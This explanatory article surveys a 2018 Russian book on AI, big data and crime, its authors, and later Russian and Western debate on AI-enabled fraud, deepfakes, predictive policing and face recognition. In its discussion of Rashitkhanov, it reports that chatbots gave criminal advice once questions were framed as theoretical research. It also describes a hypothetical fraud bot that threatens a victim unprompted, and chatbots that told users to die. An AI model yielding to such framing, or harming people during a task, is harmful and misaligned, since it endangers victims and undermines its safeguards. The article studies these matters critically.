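# "Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime" (2018) by Elena Larina and Vladimir Ovchinsky

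## What is the book, and who wrote it?

*Artificial Intelligence. Big Data. Crime* («Искусственный интеллект. Большие данные. Преступность») is a 2018 Russian book by Elena Larina, an analyst, and Vladimir Ovchinsky, a criminologist and retired police general. It is about what artificial intelligence (AI) and very large collections of records mean for crime and the police. It came out before the chatbots that brought AI to a mass public, when most of what people called AI was software that did one narrow job, such as matching faces or flagging odd payments.

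The account below of Larina and Ovchinsky's ideas is based on Ovchinsky's remarks at a public discussion in 2015 and a bookseller's description of a book the pair published in 2022. It is not based on the text of the 2018 book, which may differ from both. For the same reason, the book's publisher, length and chapter list are missing here.

### The authors

Ovchinsky, a Muscovite born in 1955, spent much of his career in the Interior Ministry, which runs Russia's police. He graduated from the ministry's academy in Omsk in 1976, served for ten years in the Moscow region's police, and then worked at the ministry's research institute until 1992. From 1995 to 1997 he was an assistant to the interior minister. He then headed Interpol's Russian bureau until 1999. The bureau, which exchanges information and requests with other countries' police about cross-border crime, was still new when he took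 over. The Soviet Union had joined Interpol only in 1990, and a presidential decree had given the bureau its legal framework in July 1996.

Ovchinsky then spent several years outside the police. He wrote for the newspaper *Moskovskiye Novosti*, spent a year as a vice-president of the aluminium company SUAL, and advised the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court from 2004 to 2011. By 2015 he was back at the ministry as an adviser to the minister. His background as a police official and lawyer gives him some authority on how investigators work and where they fail, but rather less on what a given piece of software can do.

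His more recent comments on AI should be read with some caution. In Life.ru's *«Американцам и китайцам не снилось»* (roughly, "The Americans and Chinese never dreamed of it", 2026), Ovchinsky said that Soviet work on AI had been ahead of foreign work. Soviet programmers did have successes, such as the chess program Kaissa, which won the first world computer chess championship in 1974. But a general Soviet lead is hard to reconcile with Soviet planners' decision in the late 1960s to build their main line of computers as copies of IBM's.

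Ovchinsky also belongs to the Izborsky Club, an association of conservative and nationalist intellectuals. Plus Minus' *Mity założycielskie Rosji* (2014), an article in the weekend supplement of the Polish daily *Rzeczpospolita*, dates the club's founding to September 2012, during celebrations of the 1,150th anniversary of the town of Izborsk. The novelist Alexander Prokhanov led it, and its members stood out among the groups that supported Vladimir Putin's seizure of Crimea. Some observers saw them as dangerous Stalinists in Orthodox dress, while others treated them with indulgence, partly because they quarrelled so often among themselves. The economist Boris Korneychuk takes the club's political role more seriously in *Принципы и противоречия Изборской доктрины* ("Principles and Contradictions of the Izborsk Doctrine", 2018), describing it as an intellectual centre with close ties to the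 state and placing its founding in the aftermath of that period's mass opposition protests. Ovchinsky's membership doesn't establish his views on software, but it is relevant background when he writes about how much power the state should have over citizens' data.

That question came up in 2015, when Larina and Ovchinsky took part in a round table on high-tech crime, *Высокотехнологичная преступность*. The Committee of Civil Initiatives, chaired by the former finance minister Alexei Kudrin, organised it with the PIR Center, a Moscow security think tank. The organisers introduced Larina as an expert from the enlarged working group on Interior Ministry reform. Both had therefore been close to the debate on Russian police reform three years before their book.

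### What Ovchinsky argued in 2015

Ovchinsky told the round table that Russian police had been dealing with computer crime for about fifteen years, but the country had hardly begun to discuss how new technology would affect crime as a whole. He recommended two American books published that year: *Future Crimes* by Marc Goodman, a former senior adviser to Interpol, and *The Future of Violence* by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum. From the second book, he cited a study by Stewart Baker, a former head of policy at the US Department of Homeland Security. According to Ovchinsky, Baker had compared crime over 120 years with how fast each new technology's commercial price fell and how widely it spread. Ovchinsky said Baker had proved that governments, banks and civil society would be unable to handle a coming wave of high-tech crime.

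"Proved" is too strong for a forecast. Even a close link between cheap technology and past crime doesn't account for how banks, software makers and police respond. Still, the underlying idea is reasonable. When a tool becomes cheap and common, people who could never have built it can misuse it. This was already happening, according to Ilya Sachkov, then head of the Russian cybersecurity company Group-IB, who told the same meeting that many computer criminals had no special knowledge. He said they bought finished programs with licence terms and round-the-clock technical support in several languages, and that infecting a thousand phones cost about 100 to 200 dollars on the black market.

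Ovchinsky took his figures on the scale of the problem from a United Nations crime congress held in Qatar that April. He said a study of 21 countries found that between 1 and 5% of people had been victims of traditional crimes such as theft and robbery, while as many as 17 or 18% had been victims of bank-card fraud, stolen personal data and other computer crime. He concluded that computer crime had almost four times as many victims. That ratio compares the tops of the two ranges, so it describes the worst-affected countries better than the typical one. It also gives a copied bank card the same weight as a street robbery.

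He concluded from these figures that Russians should be ready to give up some of their rights, because a cyberattack could cause an explosion at a nuclear power station or the loss of the electricity grid. Many liberal American and European scholars, he said, now accepted to their own surprise that people would have to give up some familiar rights, and in some cases let the police into their private lives. He pointed to the Patriot Act, which widened surveillance in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to newer laws in France and Britain.

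This reasoning has a gap, because the victim figures cover fraud and stolen data, while the disasters that are supposed to justify the loss of privacy are of a different kind. Widespread card fraud is a good reason to improve banking security, but it is much weaker evidence that attacks on power stations are likely, or that watching ordinary citizens would prevent them.

Ivan Begtin, who ran the non-profit Information Culture, had already argued the opposing case in the same discussion. He thought that any state, however liberal, would struggle not to use an effective tool of control once it had one, and that abuses were certain. He wanted limits on the people who operate such systems, and a public forum to discuss each new system that affects citizens' rights. He and Ovchinsky agreed about what the technology could do, but disagreed about whether criminals or the people in charge of the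 cameras and databases were the greater danger. Begtin argued for holding the technology back partly because Russia's own police were ready to intrude on private life.

### The later joint book

*Digital Revolution* (Larina and Ovchinsky, 2022) came out four years after the book on crime and covers a much wider field. It discusses AI alongside cryptocurrency, quantum computing, 5G telephone networks and the "Internet of the Body", meaning connected devices that people wear or carry inside them. The bookseller describes it as a survey for the general reader, based on "factual and research material", that also considers which countries count as cyberpowers and where Russia stands among them.

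One strand of the book is about complexity. Cars, aircraft, medical devices, payments and power grids all depend on large numbers of programs, and the more these programs depend on one another, the harder the whole system is to understand or control. The other strand sorts the uses of any advanced technology into three groups. The state and society use it for economic and social development. Armies, police and security services use it for defence and public order. Criminals and terrorists use it to do damage. According to the description, the first two uses are "for the good".

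The third group is what researchers now call malicious use of AI, in which a person deliberately uses a system to cause harm. But the scheme has no obvious place for a police force that abuses its own tools, which was Begtin's worry in 2015, or for a system that causes harm nobody intended, such as a face-matching program that leads officers to arrest the wrong man. The chapters of *Digital Revolution* may well cover such cases, but a reader who relied on the scheme alone would miss them.

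### Big data and machine learning in 2018

Big data means collections of records too large or too varied for people to analyse by hand, such as camera footage, payments, phone locations and social media posts. Thieves can steal this data, and investigators can use it to catch them. At the 2015 round table, Sachkov described a single online shop that offered about 5 million working stolen bank cards. The data came from infected payment terminals at two American retail chains, Target and Home Depot, where by his figures thieves had taken the details of 70 million and 56 million cards. Once investigators knew where the leak was, the simple remedy was for anyone who had shopped at those chains during the period in question to block their card. Finding the leak requires comparing the purchase histories of many victims to see which shop they have in common.

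This works only if the records are in one place. Sachkov said Russian police had no common database of the computer crimes under investigation, so officers in different regions could be pursuing the same gang without knowing of each other. Begtin described the opposite problem, that records persist even after people delete them. Facebook users in Germany who requested their own data had received everything they had ever posted, including what they had deleted. He expected police body cameras and drones to add more records, until cameras captured every crime from several angles.

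Such collections are usually analyzed with machine learning. In the older approach to catching card fraud, a programmer would write rules, such as one to stop any payment above a certain sum from a foreign country. With machine learning, the programmer gives the software a large number of past payments, each marked honest or fraudulent. The software adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the marks as closely as possible, then gives each new payment a score. The bank chooses the score above which it will block a payment or call the customer.

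Deep learning, which uses many layers of simple calculations, was behind most of the progress in AI in the 2010s. Some Russian scholars were already asking how the spread of digital technology would change the law. Dremlyuga and Koshel (2018), in *Искусственный интеллект как социальный регулятор* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Social Regulator"), thought program code might soon take over part of the law's job of regulating conduct.

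A high score from a machine-learning system is only a reason to look more closely. Suppose that 1,000 payments in a million are fraudulent, and that a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so about eleven of every twelve alarms will be false positives. This proportion rises as the crime gets rarer. For a bank, false positives mean some extra phone calls. If the police run the same kind of system on people instead of payments, they will put innocent people under suspicion.

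By 2018 software of this kind could recognise faces and speech, translate passably between major languages and beat the best human players at Go. Hobbyists had begun to make deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, by swapping faces in video, though a convincing result required many pictures of the target and a lot of computing time. Each system did the job it was trained for. OpenAI's first GPT language model, released in June 2018, was a research tool that needed further training for each task, and ChatGPT did not appear until November 2022. A swindler in 2018 could buy stolen data and ready-made malware, but had no general-purpose assistant to write the letters, talk to the victim and fix the code.

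## Which sources does the book draw on, and how was it received in Russia?

A limited search found no bibliography for the 2018 book, and no reviews, interviews about it or published extracts. It is therefore unclear which Western and Chinese works Larina and Ovchinsky used, or whether they read Chinese material directly or through Western accounts. Searches pairing the book with the newspaper *Zavtra*, the Izborsky Club or the book sites LiveLib and Litres returned nothing. The search did not cover the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, so reviews may well exist.

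### Possible sources

The most likely Western source is Goodman's *Future Crimes*, because Ovchinsky was already recommending it in 2015. Another candidate is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that 26 experts published in February 2018. The University of Cambridge announced it in *Global AI experts sound the alarm* as a warning about the coming decade, with hacking, surveillance and persuasion among the concerns. Its subject is close to the book's, but that alone doesn't show that Larina and Ovchinsky used the report, because anyone writing about AI and crime in 2018 would have covered many of the same topics.

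Readers comparing the two texts may want to check whether the book presents what the experts thought possible as already happening, since in 2015 Ovchinsky overstated Stewart Baker's forecast.

### Reviews

A comparable Russian monograph, Ildar Begishev and Zarina Khisamova's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law* (dated 2021), did receive two reviews in a single issue of the *Russian Journal of Criminal Law*. One *Book Review* (2020) praised its interdisciplinary approach, which the reviewer thought gave the analysis serious depth. The other *Book Review* (2020) highlighted its treatment of legal personality, meaning whether the law could treat an AI system as having its own rights and duties.

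Both reviews are dated earlier than the book. Reviewers who write before publication usually get the text from the authors or the publisher, so two early reviews are not a sure sign of wide interest. Law journals routinely review legal monographs, but Larina and Ovchinsky's title suggests a book more about technology and policing than about the criminal code, so a lack of reviews in those journals would be weak evidence about its quality.

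### What criminal lawyers cited instead

Three Russian articles on AI and crime, published between 2021 and 2026, do not cite the book. They are too few to show that criminologists ignored it, but they give some idea of the debate the book might have contributed to.

The earliest, *Использование искусственного интеллекта в преступных целях* ("The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Criminal Purposes", 2021), has 22 references, none of them to Larina or Ovchinsky. Its main argument is that AI makes a crime more dangerous to society because the program separates the offender from the victim. Offenders who never meet their victims feel safer, and can pose as someone else and escape both punishment and public disgrace.

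This reasoning could support treating the use of AI as an aggravating circumstance, which is a reason for a heavier sentence. But a forged letter or a telephone call also keeps the offender at a distance, so a lawyer would have to show that AI makes the crime more dangerous in a way that older tools do not.

Valery Lapshin, a law professor at Yugra State University in Siberia, rejected special treatment of this kind. In *Технология искусственного интеллекта как потенциальная угроза* ("Artificial Intelligence Technology as a Potential Threat", 2022), he argued that no machine could yet act outside human awareness and control, so AI was a means of committing crimes and existing law was enough. He cited the articles of Russia's criminal code on transport safety, computer information and careless harm to life or health, and saw little reason to add a separate offence or a heavier penalty for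 using AI.

Lapshin was far more alarmed about the future. He cited a forecast from neurophysiologists at the Russian Academy of Sciences that a full analogue of the human brain would exist within 20 to 30 years. He thought such a machine might conclude that people were in its way. He wanted AI that can function independently of human will to be classed as a weapon of mass destruction under national and international law, and he wanted those laws to make developing or using it a crime.

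A weak point is Lapshin's claim that the programmer has already put every possible decision into the software. That is true of software that follows written rules but not of machine learning, and the 2021 article was right to describe modern systems as trained, not programmed. The distinction matters for deciding who is to blame, because a court can question a programmer who wrote the harmful decision, but if the system learned the behaviour from thousands of examples, perhaps nobody chose or foresaw it.

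Lapshin's article appeared in a journal hosted on the website of an Interior Ministry university. Ovchinsky, a retired police general, might expect to have readers there, but Lapshin's reference list includes neither him nor Larina. For international rules on AI, Lapshin cites Begishev and Khisamova, which is understandable in an article about law.

### Rashitkhanov's article

The third article is a better test because its subject is very close to the book's. Ruslan Rashitkhanov heads a laboratory for legal research on national security at Gubkin University in Moscow. In *Трансформация преступности под влиянием искусственного интеллекта* ("The Transformation of Crime under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence", January 2026), he complains that too few scholars have studied AI's effect on crime itself, though some have studied how AI can be used to prevent it. Judging by its title, the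 2018 book should help fill that gap, but Rashitkhanov does not mention it.

Rashitkhanov does know Ovchinsky's work. He cites the 2024 printing of *Criminology of the Digital World*, Ovchinsky's textbook for master's students, which may have been more convenient to cite in an academic article. His bibliography has only ten entries, so the absence of the 2018 book is little evidence of what he thought of it.

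Rashitkhanov's central claim is that AI has not yet created any new kind of crime. Fraud is still fraud whether the swindler works face to face, by telephone or through a program. What changes is how many crimes one person can commit and how little skill they require, and he finds the loss of the skill barrier the most worrying part. He sorts the changes into seven groups:

- automating repetitive work, such as sending phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or card details
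- forging documents, voices, pictures and video
- getting past security filters
- using AI as a criminal adviser
- tailoring an attack to a particular victim
- losing control of the AI during a crime
- building AI solely for criminal use

His examples of forgery fit the claim well, because forged papers and false orders from the boss are old tricks that AI made cheaper and more convincing. An online service called OnlyFake sold realistic images of passports and driving licences from 26 countries for 15 dollars each, and customers used them to register on financial platforms. In another case, criminals imitated the voice of the head of a German parent company and persuaded its British energy subsidiary to send 243,000 dollars to a supposed supplier in Hungary.

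The claim that there are no new crimes is harder to defend for sexual deepfakes. Rashitkhanov himself notes that Britain was considering a law against making them. Governments propose new offences when they think the existing ones leave something out, so here AI had helped to create conduct that the old categories did not fully cover.

Rashitkhanov ran a small experiment to show how easily a chatbot can be used for advice on committing crimes. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can sometimes get an answer by describing the question as theoretical or as part of research. He reports that this worked on a version of ChatGPT that he calls 4.0, and that a similar test on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, gave similar results. The experiment shows that the trick could work, but not how often. The journal received the article in May 2025, so the result may not hold for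 models used in late 2026.

The evidence on loss of control is weaker. Rashitkhanov imagines a swindler who sets a program to chat with strangers and persuade them to hand over money. When one victim does not respond, the program threatens to kill them and take revenge on their mother, which the swindler never asked for. Rashitkhanov says such things may already have happened but names no case. He points instead to a Google chatbot that told a user to die, and to the suicides of a Belgian man and a 14-year-old American boy after they had used chatbots. These cases raise serious questions about consumer products, but none involved a criminal who lost control of a tool.

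He also expects crimes committed with AI, especially unreported ones, to grow in geometric progression. He gives no crime figures over time to support this, and unreported crime is the hardest kind to count.

Rashitkhanov cites Ovchinsky when he discusses AI built for crime, which he calls "dark AI". In the textbook, Ovchinsky wrote that criminals have plenty of material for building their own powerful AI platforms, because almost all open-source AI projects are "containers", platforms to which anyone can attach outside programs, services and databases. Rashitkhanov compares a container to a construction kit.

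"Almost all" is too broad, since many open-source projects are single models or code libraries. The comparison also leaves out a more important danger. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The developer can't cut that user off, and the user can retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses criminal requests.

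Rashitkhanov thinks DeepSeek supports Ovchinsky's argument, because he mistakenly believes its developers were the first to release a model of this type openly. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, well before the DeepSeek release that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. The mistake does not weaken Ovchinsky's argument, since it means that criminals had access to capable open models for longer than Rashitkhanov supposed. Even so, Rashitkhanov knew of no proven case of a purpose-built criminal system that came close to the leading commercial models, and the criminals he describes were adapting other people's models.

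## What did the book forecast about crime, and what has happened since?

A limited search found neither reviews of the 2018 book nor any of its forecasts, so we cannot tell which of Larina and Ovchinsky's predictions came true or what they missed. Events since 2018 are documented in the areas the book probably covers, judging by its title, and anyone with a copy can compare them with its predictions.

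To be testable, a forecast must specify a type of crime or a police method and roughly when to expect it. A general warning that AI will help criminals is too vague. It also matters whether others had already made the same forecast, and the best source for checking this is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by 26 experts.

### Fraud and deepfakes

The 26 experts looked about five years ahead and expected AI to make existing kinds of attack cheaper and easier to aim at particular people. They thought chatbots might win a victim's trust through long conversations, and that an attacker might eventually pose as someone else on a video call. If Larina and Ovchinsky gave similar warnings, they were right, but others had already given them.

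The voice fraud against the British energy company took place in 2019, a year after the book was published. A fraud by video call came to light in early 2024, when Hong Kong police described how an employee of a multinational company, later named as the engineering firm Arup, had joined a call in which all the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. The employee then sent the criminals about 25 million dollars.

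Russian lawyers were slower to treat this as a present danger. As late as 2021, *Использование искусственного интеллекта в преступных целях* described the active criminal use of AI as something to expect soon. By October 2026, the chairman of Russia's Supreme Court, Igor Krasnov, was talking about it as part of judges' ordinary work. In a speech at a legal conference in Bishkek, reported by Lenta.ru, he listed deepfakes among the new threats and said it was becoming harder to establish whether digital evidence was reliable and admissible. A guilty defendant can also claim that a genuine recording is a deepfake.

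It is much harder to say how much crime AI has added. Irina Efremova reports in *Криминологическая характеристика компьютерной преступности* ("The Criminological Characteristics of Computer Crime", *Lex Russica*, 2025) that the number of computer crimes in Russia rose by a third between 2020 and 2023 and that the damage exceeded 210 billion roubles. The number of crimes therefore grew by about 10% a year, which is serious but not explosive. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't explain most of the rise.

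More recent figures have the same limitation. The Investigative Committee, the federal agency that handles many of Russia's most serious cases, investigated 36,600 cases involving information technology in three years, according to SecurityLab, a Russian computer security news site. About 9,500 of them concerned theft. The total covers cases in which somebody used a computer, a phone or the internet, and most may have had nothing to do with AI. It also leaves out the far larger number that the ordinary police handle. In the United States, the FBI's internet crime centre reported losses of 16.6 billion dollars for 2024, a third more than the year before, but that figure also covers every kind of online crime.

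A forecast that criminals would use AI to impersonate people has come true. But these totals can't confirm or refute a forecast that AI would cause a large rise in crime, because they don't separate the frauds that depended on AI from those that would have happened anyway.

The biggest change since 2018 is probably the general-purpose chatbot. According to the publisher's blurb for *Artificial Intelligence and Crime*, a 2026 collection of published research, systems such as ChatGPT are fundamentally reshaping both crime and law enforcement. "Fundamentally" is promotional language, but the practical difference is real. Experts in 2018 had imagined chatbots that attackers would build or adapt for fraud. They paid much less attention to the possibility that respectable companies would offer everyone a capable assistant and that fraudsters would use it too. If Larina and Ovchinsky foresaw this,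 it would be the most impressive forecast in their book.

AI systems have also become targets. At a conference in November 2026, Alexander Volevodz, who heads the criminal law department at MGIMO, the Foreign Ministry's university in Moscow, described attacks on neural networks as a new phenomenon. He said they had belonged to science fiction until recently, according to the legal news agency RAPSI. But researchers had been showing for years that small changes to a picture could make software misread it, and that tampering with the training examples could change what a system learned. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* discussed both methods.

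### Predictive policing

Predictive policing uses past data to estimate where crime is likely, or who is likely to commit or suffer it, and directs officers accordingly. Police in Los Angeles were using it years before 2018, so if the book said that police would adopt such software, it would have been describing existing practice.

One of the most detailed public checks of predictive policing used forecasts from the year the book came out. In 2023 the American news organisation The Markup examined 23,631 forecasts that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had produced for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each forecast named a type of crime, a small area and a period of time. The journalists included only forecasts for places that officers had not then patrolled, because a patrol might have frightened the offender away. When they compared these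 forecasts with later crime reports, fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a reported crime of the right type. For burglary the rate was about 0.1%.

These numbers are poor, but they don't prove that the software was useless. Crime in any one small area during a single shift is rare, so even a good system would be wrong most of the time. A fairer test would compare the software with a human analyst who had the same records. George Mohler and colleagues did this in randomised trials with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. They reported in 2015 that their software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, which is a reason for caution. These results and The Markup's could both be correct, because software can predict more crime than an analyst and still make hundreds of wrong predictions for every correct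 one.

Several American police forces stopped using such systems. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, citing its cost, and Santa Cruz, an early customer, banned predictive policing two months later. Plainfield also dropped the software, and a police captain there told The Markup that officers had hardly used it.

A forecast that predictive policing would become routine has done badly in the United States, and European Union law now restricts the version aimed at individuals. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places, so a system like Plainfield's would probably remain legal.

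The idea is still popular with Russian officials. In June 2026, participants in a forensic science session at the St Petersburg legal forum concluded that their field was becoming a system for forecasting, big-data analysis and preventing threats, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported. But in *Интеллектуальные системы распознавания образов и смысла* ("Intelligent Systems for Recognising Images and Meaning", 2024), Anna Zharova of the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of State and Law found no reports on what predictive analysis of big data had achieved in preventing crime.

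### Face recognition and investigation in Russia

Russian police have used AI more visibly to find people. Moscow started connecting face recognition to its street cameras in 2017, so this too had begun before the book appeared.

In November 2026 Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, told the state news service Vesti that the city now had 60 times fewer burglaries of flats and that car theft had almost disappeared. One of the article's headlines credits AI for this, but the text describes AI as only one of the causes. Sobyanin did not say which year he was comparing with. A 60-fold fall would mean that more than 98% of burglaries had stopped, and cameras are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Burglary and car theft fell steeply in many Western countries from the 1990s, long before cities had face recognition, partly because locks and car immobilisers improved. Without yearly figures and a comparison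 with similar cities, nobody can tell how much of Moscow's fall is due to AI.

The same cameras have helped police find people who posed no danger. In 2019 Nikolai Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him and detained him a week later, and a court fined him. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that officers had used face recognition and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Begtin had called this kind of abuse certain in 2015.

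Investigators also use AI to sort evidence. Alexander Bastrykin, the head of the Investigative Committee, said that in one case software had processed more than 3,000 video files and identified over 400 people. According to SecurityLab's account of his interview with the Interfax news agency, this helped investigators find people who had raised money for terrorist and extremist crimes. Searching two terabytes of video by hand would take a very long time, so the practical benefit is easy to believe. But SecurityLab doesn't report how many of those identified were suspects or how many matches were wrong. "Extremist" is also a broad term in Russian law, and courts have convicted people for donating to the opposition politician Alexei Navalny's foundation.

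Bastrykin thinks AI is useful for well-defined data but can misjudge shades of meaning and make mistakes about law, so he considers it too early to use it where a decision needs human judgement. In October 2026, a Channel Five report described tasks that courts and investigators could give to AI, with people still making the final decisions. Any forecast that machines would be deciding Russian criminal cases by now was wrong.

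### Heavier sentences for using AI

By July 2026 the Investigative Committee had drafted a change to the criminal code that would make the use of information and communication technology, including AI, an aggravating circumstance for any crime. Bastrykin said courts would consider what part the technology had played when deciding whether to lengthen a sentence. He said the rule is meant for crimes in which the technology was the main tool or greatly increased the harm, such as online fraud, illegal trade in data and attacks on critical infrastructure.

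The draft covers much more than AI. Almost every modern fraud involves a phone or the internet, so a lot would depend on how judges decided when the technology mattered enough. Bastrykin defends the broad wording by arguing that lawmakers could not add AI to every relevant article of the code, and that detailed definitions would soon be out of date. This is a fair point, but the broad wording would leave defendants with little idea of when the heavier sentence applies. Russian law already treats using VPNs and proxy servers to reach blocked sites as an aggravating factor when it is part of a crime.

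The Interior Ministry made a narrower proposal on 24 September. Sergei Kalinin, a senior official in its computer crime department, wanted the use of AI to count as an aggravating factor in offences such as slander, illegal access to computer data and the creation of malware, according to Nakanune.ru. The case is clearest for slander, because a fake video of someone committing a crime can be far more convincing than a written lie. It is weaker for malware, because a malicious program does the same damage whether a person or a chatbot wrote it.

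Neither proposal appears to have become law by late November 2026. On 25 November Ekaterina Torkunova, a professor at MGIMO, was still asking whether the use of AI should be an aggravating circumstance or the basis of separate offences. RAPSI reported that she preferred separate offences and asked whether the developer, the user or whoever controls a self-learning algorithm should be held responsible for a crime committed with it. The Investigative Committee was also working with ministries on a set of bills against the criminal use of deepfakes.

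Longer sentences may have little effect anyway. The Moscow lawyer Andrei Knyazev told Vesti in July that the Committee's change would "probably" help, but that it would help more if the police set up specialist units and hired younger people who understood the technology. He also pointed out that many of the offenders are abroad. A heavier penalty will do little to deter swindlers who don't expect Russian police to reach them.
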